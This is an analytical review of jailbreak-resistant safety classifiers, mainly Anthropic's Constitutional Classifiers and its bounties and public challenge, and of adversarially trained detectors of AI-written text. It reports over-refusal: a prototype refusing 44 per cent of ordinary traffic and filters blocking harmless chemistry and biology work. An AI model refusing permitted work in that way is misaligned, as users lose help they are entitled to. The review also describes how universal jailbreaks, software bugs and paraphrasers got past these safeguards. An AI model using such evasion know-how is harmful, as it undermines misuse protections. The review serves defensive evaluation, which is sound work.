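To compare training sets, Sharma and colleagues measured the share of synthetic attacks that a classifier caught at a fixed false positive rate. More training data raised this share substantially. In an experiment with a quarter of the full data, using more kinds of rewriting generally raised it too. Larger classifiers also caught more attacks.

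Adding examples written from the permitted categories improved robustness by more than 40 per cent, even though the comparison classifier also had the fixed pool of harmless text. Leaving out any one of the three permitted groups made the results worse, especially for the output classifier. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful text because they allow a lower threshold. A classifier that gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions needs a high threshold to keep false alarms within the limit, and then it misses the subtler attacks.

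The automated attacks were harder to use. Many that seemed to succeed had not obtained an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifier worse on the automated tests. Even training on attacks that had produced harmful output made the classifier refuse too many harmless prompts. DuoGuard's rewrites have a similar problem, since a text can keep the label "harmful" after its meaning has changed. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if the answer it obtained overlapped enough with an unrestricted model's answer to the original question.

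The researchers balanced the remaining attacks with about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and questions together made up less than 2 per cent of the training data. The prototype was trained on both and seemed to benefit. The researchers left both out of the later version because some of the "harmless" questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy.

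Classifiers that started from the finished version of Claude also did worse than those that started from the raw model, which Anthropic had not yet trained to be helpful and harmless. This is probably because the finished version had already learned a different rule about what counts as harmful. For instance, it might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the filter's rules forbid only chemical weapons.

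### A prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic

In the first of two evaluations, people attacked a prototype. Anthropic organised a bounty through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Anthropic chose 405 participants from 800 applicants and estimates that 183 actively took part. Each participant received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

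The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary uses the lower end, "over 3,000". A language model graded the answers against a checklist of what an unrestricted model's answers usually contained. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half of that detail. No report contained answers to more than five questions at the unrestricted model's level of detail, and no participant got such answers to more than six across all their reports.

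One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

This is strong evidence that the prototype was hard to attack, but the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat website. The result therefore doesn't show that a version with a higher threshold would be as hard to attack, even if it were trained in a similar way.

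A bounty also tests a filter only against the people who take part, and only for as long as they think the reward is worth their time. Active participants spent an average of about 26 hours each. They earned the reward as soon as an answer reached half the unrestricted level of detail, so they had little reason to go further. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions, since the easiest had more than 30 successful answers and the hardest had four.

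The participants' prompts also had label problems. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of them on several versions of the system. Even the unrestricted model gave harmful answers to only about 16 per cent, probably because people had reworded the questions until many no longer asked for anything dangerous. The figure fell to 14 per cent with Claude's ordinary training, 2 per cent with the input classifier, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers.

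### Synthetic attacks on a later version

The second evaluation used different classifiers, which were smaller and needed less compute to run, with the chemical weapons rules described above. The researchers tested this version with automated attacks instead of human attackers. They built the attacks on ten questions by combining known techniques and ways of rewriting text, and set aside 5,681 attacks whose techniques did not occur in the training data. The system with classifiers refused more than 95 per cent of these held-out attacks, compared with 14 per cent for Claude without classifiers.

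The same research team chose the techniques for both the synthetic attacks and the training data, and similar language models did much of the rewriting. Holding out some techniques makes the test harder, although the output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the held-out attacks often made Claude's answers worse, and that the poor answers looked suspicious. Neither set includes attacks the team never thought of. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the successor system, that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up fitting their filters to a limited set of cases.

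In a test for false alarms on 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that the increase was not statistically significant. That doesn't cast doubt on the increase, because a filter can only add refusals to those the model already makes. If all 19 were additional refusals by the filter, the true increase probably lies between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The classifiers also required 23.7 per cent more computation.

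The classifiers raised false alarms more often on chemistry questions than the average suggests. Claude itself refused 3.6 per cent of harmless chemistry questions from real users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 per cent. They also flagged 1.5 per cent of one set of chemistry exam questions and 26 per cent of a harder, graduate-level set. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these exam questions while catching the same share of attacks, so part of the problem seems to be the small classifiers' lack of chemistry knowledge.

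### The public challenge of February 2025

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them using a universal jailbreak and another using a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

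The prototype had withstood attacks for a similar number of hours, but the two contests differed in too many ways for a direct comparison. In the public challenge, an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them after the first successful attack. Both differences made the challenge easier than a real attack.

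Incentives may have mattered as well. Anthropic announced the main prizes on the third day, and all the successes came after that. If the test had ended on the fifth day, it would have found no universal jailbreak. Finding none in an earlier test is therefore limited evidence that none existed, much as a sample without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

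The first system judged prompts and replies separately. Further tests by Anthropic showed that this was a weakness, because some replies look harmless without their prompts. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges each reply together with its prompt. This was more robust but cost 50 per cent more to run.

They then reduced the compute needed by using two stages. A classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because the user notices them only if the second stage agrees.

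In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results, which takes almost no extra computation. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and a separate classifier's score. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier are less alike than those of two separate classifiers, so combining them catches more attacks than either catches alone.

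Training the probe required a new loss because the same text can have different labels in different replies. If two replies begin with the same harmless sentence and only one goes on to become harmful, that sentence is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, and an ordinary loss pushes its score towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens and give far more weight to positions with high scores for harm. A position with a raw score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. Scoring the opening sentence as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a high score on a harmless reply still adds a lot.

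Paid attackers tested four systems, each with eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" here means an attack that answered at least six of them with half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Cost of the filter (older design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
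| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is well established. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1 per cent for one of the company's larger models.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage system before it, attackers would have about a 48 per cent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it were only as robust as the rebuilt older design, the chance would be about 12 per cent.

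A bounty can easily miss attacks that need more skill or patience than its participants bring. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty found one for the two-stage system without the probe either, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The only universal attack on the exchange classifier took its finder 100 hours, about four times as long as the average active participant spent on the original prototype.

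The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The filter ran in the background and recorded what it would have blocked. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. But the rebuilt older design already refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop came before the change in design. The two earlier systems in the table refused slightly less than the final one, although their figures come from different weeks.

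At this level, a million exchanges produce 500 flags, which may be few enough for people to review. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful and the filter caught 90 of them, 18 per cent of its flags would be correct. For the filter in the earlier example, which had a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent, the figure was 0.6 per cent.

### Filters in current models

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a low refusal rate is hard to keep when the range of blocked topics grows. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, after finding in tests that the model could help somebody develop a biological weapon in ways that no other source could. When the classifier flags a request, an older, less capable model answers instead. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's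 biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the filter and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this classifier. It rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained. This took weeks, whereas collecting and labelling new data by hand might have taken months. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier passed about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to the older model, which fits the earlier finding that detailed permitted categories matter. The 85 per cent figure measures only how much less the filter blocks. Anthropic states that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate.

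Anthropic deliberately keeps a safety margin by having the filter block some requests that are very likely harmless. The filter also still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development, because the same knowledge can be used to make medicines or weapons. Better training data can narrow the margin but can't settle how to handle these professional requests, since two people may send the same text with different intentions. False alarms can also increase again. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2026) warned that users may see more of them while the company adapts its classifiers to new threats.

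Adaptive attackers have since got past deployed filters. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had to train a new classifier against one technique that bypassed Fable 5's filters. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but this figure does not show how well it would block new attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes sophisticated groups that continuously test the company's safeguards. Such groups are unlikely to report what they find through a bounty.

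Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Tests of a classifier itself could not have revealed this or the software error in the first bounty.

### What live traffic can measure

Live traffic is the best source of information about false alarms because it is the deployment distribution. The filter cannot wrongly block a larger share of exchanges than it flags, so a flag rate of 0.05 per cent sets an upper limit on the share of all exchanges wrongly blocked, with no need to label conversations.

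It provides no such limit on misses. A harmful exchange that the filter lets through looks like any other unflagged exchange, so finding it means checking the 99.95 per cent of exchanges that were not flagged. Random checks would need enormous samples, for the same reasons as with the injury filter, and attackers try to make their requests look ordinary.

A second detector can find some of what the first one misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which, after each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Since June 2026, this method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Any estimate based only on those other methods would have counted these cases as harmless.

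The second detector's misses are also hard to measure. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, self-assessment flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of those with high priority. These percentages exclude harmful conversations that both miss, so the true miss rate could be much higher than 22 per cent.

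## Detectors of machine-written text trained against a paraphraser

Unlike a safety filter, which classifies a text by its content, a detector of machine-written text classifies it by whether a person or a language model wrote it. The same sentence can come from either, and machine-written text changes with every new language model. Universities use these detectors on students' essays, and students can try to get past them with a paraphraser, a program that rewords a text while keeping its meaning.

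### How RADAR trains its detector

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a detector and a paraphraser against each other. They took 160,000 documents from the web, gave a language model the first 30 tokens of each, and had it write a continuation, with texts limited to 200 tokens. Every human text therefore had a machine-written counterpart with the same opening. Training then repeats these steps:

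1. *Rewording.* The paraphraser, a language model called T5-large, rewords a batch of machine-written texts.
2. *Scoring.* The detector, a version of RoBERTa, gives each paraphrase a probability of being human. This probability is the paraphraser's reward.
3. *Updating the paraphraser.* A reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation, makes rewordings with above-average rewards more likely and limits how far the paraphraser can change in one update. A small bonus for varied output discourages it from relying on one trick.
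4. *Updating the detector.* The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the paraphrases.

The process stops when the detector no longer improves on held-out texts. With $D$ for the probability of "human" and $h$, $m$ and $p$ for a human text, a machine text and its paraphrase, the detector's loss is

$$-\log D(h)\;-\;\lambda\log\big(1-D(m)\big)\;-\;\lambda\log\big(1-D(p)\big)$$

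Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight on the loss from each machine text, to 0.5 because there are two machine texts for every human one. Suppose the detector gives the human text a 0.8 probability of being human-written, the original machine text 0.3 and the paraphrase 0.6. The loss is then $0.22+0.18+0.46=0.86$. More than half of it comes from the paraphrase, and the paraphraser's reward is 0.6, the probability the detector gave the paraphrase.

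RADAR's setup is close to a generative adversarial network, except that the developer keeps the detector rather than the generator. The paraphraser's reward does not depend on whether the paraphrase preserves the meaning. A change in meaning cannot make the label wrong, as it could in DuoGuard, because everything RADAR's paraphraser writes is machine-written by definition.

### Results on the models of 2023

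Hu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight language models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters: Pythia, two versions of Dolly, Palmyra, Camel, GPT-J, LLaMA and Vicuna. They tested on news articles, Wikipedia passages, stories from Reddit and English essays by non-native speakers. To test against a paraphraser not used in training, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve shows the share of machine texts that a detector flags against the share of human texts that it flags, as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random machine text gets a higher machine score than a random human text, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. These are averages over the eight models and four datasets:

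| Detector | Not paraphrased | RADAR's own paraphraser | Unseen paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |

Log rank measures how high each word ranks in a language model's list of likely next words. Machine-written text tends to use words near the top. RADAR's paraphraser learned to avoid them so well that its texts looked more human by this measure than text written by people, which is why the score falls far below 0.5.

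RADAR beat the best rival detector by 0.206 on text from the unseen paraphraser, which Hu and colleagues report as a relative gain of 31.64 per cent. It was slightly worse than three of the other detectors on unparaphrased text. RADAR's detectors also worked on text from some models they had not been trained on. Three of the eight scored above 0.8 on text by GPT-4, and the best reached 0.915.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversary. OpenAI's detector was trained on text from GPT-2, an older model, while each RADAR detector was trained on text from the model it was tested on. Hu and colleagues did not train the same detector without a paraphraser or with a fixed one.

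### Attacks other than paraphrasing

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides something closer to that comparison. It also proposes a new system, GREATER, whose adversary replaces single words instead of rewording whole texts. The adversary uses a separate, openly available model to identify the words that matter most for detection, then replaces them one at a time, in order of importance, until the detector misclassifies the text. It then restores every original word it can without undoing the misclassification. Each training step updates both the adversary and the detector.

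The table shows the share of attacks on machine-written texts that succeeded against four detectors:

| Attack | No defence | Trained on ready-made paraphrases | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Mixed small edits | 34.7% | 32.3% | 18.8% | 8.9% |
| Typing errors during generation | 60.1% | 59.7% | 41.5% | 1.1% |
| GREATER's word replacement | 96.6% | 84.3% | 71.0% | 46.1% |

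Training on ready-made paraphrases already removed most of the weakness to paraphrasing, so an adversary that learns may have added only the last few points of improvement. RADAR also protected mostly against paraphrasing. GREATER resisted a wider range of changes, but its own adversary still evaded it almost half the time.

These figures cover only machine-written texts. A detector that labeled every text machine-written would resist all the attacks, so a low attack success rate is useful only alongside a low false positive rate.

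### False accusations and the threshold

A false positive by a detector of machine-written text can mean accusing an innocent student of cheating. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 AI-text classifier wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human texts in a set of difficult cases and caught 26 per cent of machine-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023.

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, measured both kinds of error on student essays, many by people learning English. The three work at Pangram Labs, a company that sells a detector. They also tested machine-written essays after treatment by "humanisers", online tools that reword text to get it past detectors. With each detector at its recommended threshold, the results were:

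| Detector | Machine-written essays caught | Humanised machine essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 70.7% | 79.3% | 51.9% |
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram's baseline | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| DAMAGE (baseline plus humanised training texts) | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, RADAR would flag 71 of them and wrongly flag about 467 of the 900 written by students. Raising its threshold does not solve the problem. When Masrour and colleagues set every detector to flag 5 per cent of human essays, RADAR caught 3.3 per cent of the machine-written ones, which is no better than chance.

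RADAR did better on paraphrased machine texts from RAID, a public benchmark. Masrour and colleagues found that it detected 62.4 per cent of them at the same false positive rate, so its failure on the student essays does not extend to all writing.

The threshold also explains most of DAMAGE's apparent gain. At the recommended thresholds, adding humanised texts to the training data raised the share of humanised essays caught by 24 points, but it also increased the number of human essays wrongly flagged more than twelvefold. With both detectors set to flag 5 per cent of human essays, the share caught rose only from 95.7 to 98.3 per cent. That gain is still useful, since it more than halves the number of misses, and humanised texts made up only 0.68 per cent of the training data before the researchers repeated them 18 times.

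RADAR's adversary rewrites only machine text, so it can reveal machine text that the detector misses but not human text that it wrongly flags. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes running Pangram's detector on a large collection of human texts to find false positives, having a language model write a counterpart to each, and retraining the detector on the false positives and their counterparts. This lowered the false positive rate across several kinds of writing, including email, which the training data did not contain.

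Whether some texts count as machine-written depends on the labelling rule. Masrour and colleagues label a human-written essay as human even after a tool rewords it, while Hu and colleagues label paraphrased human text as machine-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on human-written research abstracts that AI had polished. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of these and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. Yet Pangram missed about 97 per cent or more of fully synthetic abstracts after a humaniser had reworded them. An author who uses AI only for permitted editing may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to deceive.

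That miss rate is almost the reverse of Pangram's own result on humanised essays a year and a half earlier. The two tests used different kinds of writing, so they do not show that the detector got worse. They suggest that robustness to one set of humanisers on student essays is weak evidence of robustness to another set on abstracts.

### A limit for every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that no training method can overcome. It depends on the total variation distance, the measure from 0 to 1 that also came up for image generators, between the distribution $M$ of machine texts and the distribution $H$ of human texts:

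$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H)=\max_A\,\big|M(A)-H(A)\big|=\tfrac12\sum_s\big|M(s)-H(s)\big|$$

Here $A$ is any set of texts and $s$ any single text. The distance is the largest possible difference between the shares of machine and human texts that fall in the same set. For every detector,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\;\le\;\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

With a distance of 0.2, the limit is $0.5+0.2-0.02=0.68$.

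The proof follows from the definition of TV. The texts that a detector flags at any threshold form a set, so the share of machine texts flagged can exceed the share of human texts flagged by at most TV. The ROC curve therefore cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area above this line is a right triangle with legs of length $1-\mathrm{TV}$, so the area below it is $1-(1-\mathrm{TV})^2/2$, which is the same formula.

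A detector can reach this limit in some cases. Suppose 20 per cent of machine texts are of a kind that people never write, 20 per cent of human texts are of a kind that machines never write, and the rest have the same distribution. The best detector gives the first kind the highest score, the second kind the lowest, and all other texts the same score in between. Its AUROC is exactly 0.68.

In other cases, the best detector falls short of the limit. Suppose the only difference is a phrase that occurs in 60 per cent of machine texts and 40 per cent of human ones. The distance is again 0.2, but the best possible AUROC is 0.60.

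The area can be fairly high even when the detector would be useless for accusing anyone. If at most 1 per cent of human texts may be flagged, the best detector catches 21 per cent of machine texts in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. Catching 90 per cent requires a distance of at least 0.89.

An adversarial example needs a clear correct label, which text lacks where human and machine writing overlap. More training data can bring a detector closer to the best possible one, but cannot determine who wrote a sentence that people and machines write equally often. Hu and colleagues describe a text close to this case. It was nearly identical to the human news article from which the language model had started, and RADAR gave it a 0.3 per cent probability of being machine-written.

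Processing a text before scoring it cannot reduce the overlap either. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases every incoming text five times and scores the paraphrases, so that an attacker no longer controls the exact wording. This lowered the AUROC of the Fast-DetectGPT detector from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrases reflected the paraphraser's style more than the original author's.

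The theorem does not give the size of the distance for real texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, but this is an assumption. Developers do not necessarily train a chatbot to write like a typical person, and a model could become more capable while keeping a recognisable style.

### Longer texts and repeated samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but point out that a detector may have more than one text to work with. An account on a social network, for example, may have hundreds of posts. If all $n$ texts come from the same source and are independent of each other, the distance that matters is the one between whole collections:

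$$\mathrm{TV}(M^{n},H^{n})\;=\;1-e^{-n\,I+o(n)}$$

Here $I$, the Chernoff information, is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and $o(n)$ is a correction that becomes negligible relative to $n$ as $n$ grows. The distance therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast, and so does the limit on the AUROC. More texts are needed when the distance for a single text is smaller, and in their formula, halving that distance quadruples the number of texts.

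In the earlier example, a detector can count how many of an account's texts contain the phrase. Its AUROC is 0.60 with one text, about 0.92 with 25 and 0.998 with 100.

Chakraborty and colleagues found similar improvements in experiments. On GPT-2 text, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one sample to 0.97 with two independent ones. OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors improved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as texts became longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by roughly 15 per cent, but performance still improved with longer texts.

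The result describes the best possible detector, and a real one may behave differently. Hu and colleagues found that RADAR was worse at detecting paraphrased texts when they were longer.

Independence is a strong assumption, especially for sentences in a single essay, which share a subject and a style. If 100 texts always either all contain the phrase or all lack it, they provide no more evidence than one. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to texts that fall into groups, such as paragraphs on the same topic. Texts within a group may depend on each other, but the groups must be independent. The number of texts needed grows with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence within them.

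One person's texts are also not independent draws from everything that people write. Someone who uses the phrase in 60 per cent of their texts will look more like a machine with every text they submit, so additional samples make a false accusation more likely. The theorem avoids this because its human distribution describes the whole population, whereas a teacher or a moderator judges one person. A further problem is that one account may post both human and machine-written texts.

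The reply is therefore most convincing for networks of automated accounts with many unrelated posts, and is less useful to a teacher with a single essay.

### Text from newer models

A detector trained on text from some models can also fail on text from others, even when that text is easy to distinguish from human writing. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) tested detectors on three models absent from their training data. Several established methods scored below 65 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The paper's own method reached 92.3 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 89.5 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 68.9 per cent on GPT-5. It treats unusually large variation in how one sentence leads to the next as a sign of machine writing. GPT-5's text seems to vary unusually little, so a feature that identifies one model's text as machine-written can make another's look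 human.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested trained detectors on text by DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their miss rates varied so much that the paper concludes the detectors had learned patterns of particular datasets, despite scoring well on benchmarks. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) also found that two older detectors lost accuracy on text by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The paper's own method, which tries to separate general signs of machine writing from those of a particular model, held up better.

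Training a detector against a paraphraser does not necessarily prepare it for other changes in machine-written text. The paraphraser rewords the output of models the developer already has, and it adds its own patterns to the text. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewording by a small language model sometimes made text easier to detect because it added such patterns.

To retrain a detector, a developer can easily generate thousands of texts with each new model and label them with certainty. Reliable human texts are harder to find because people now also write with AI. Masrour and colleagues use human texts from before 2022, which can be labeled safely but don't include examples of how people write today.

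In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts published from 2013 to 2015, but 14.9 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 8.9 per cent of the later ones. Some researchers had probably used AI to write the later abstracts, so nobody can tell how many of these flags were false positives.
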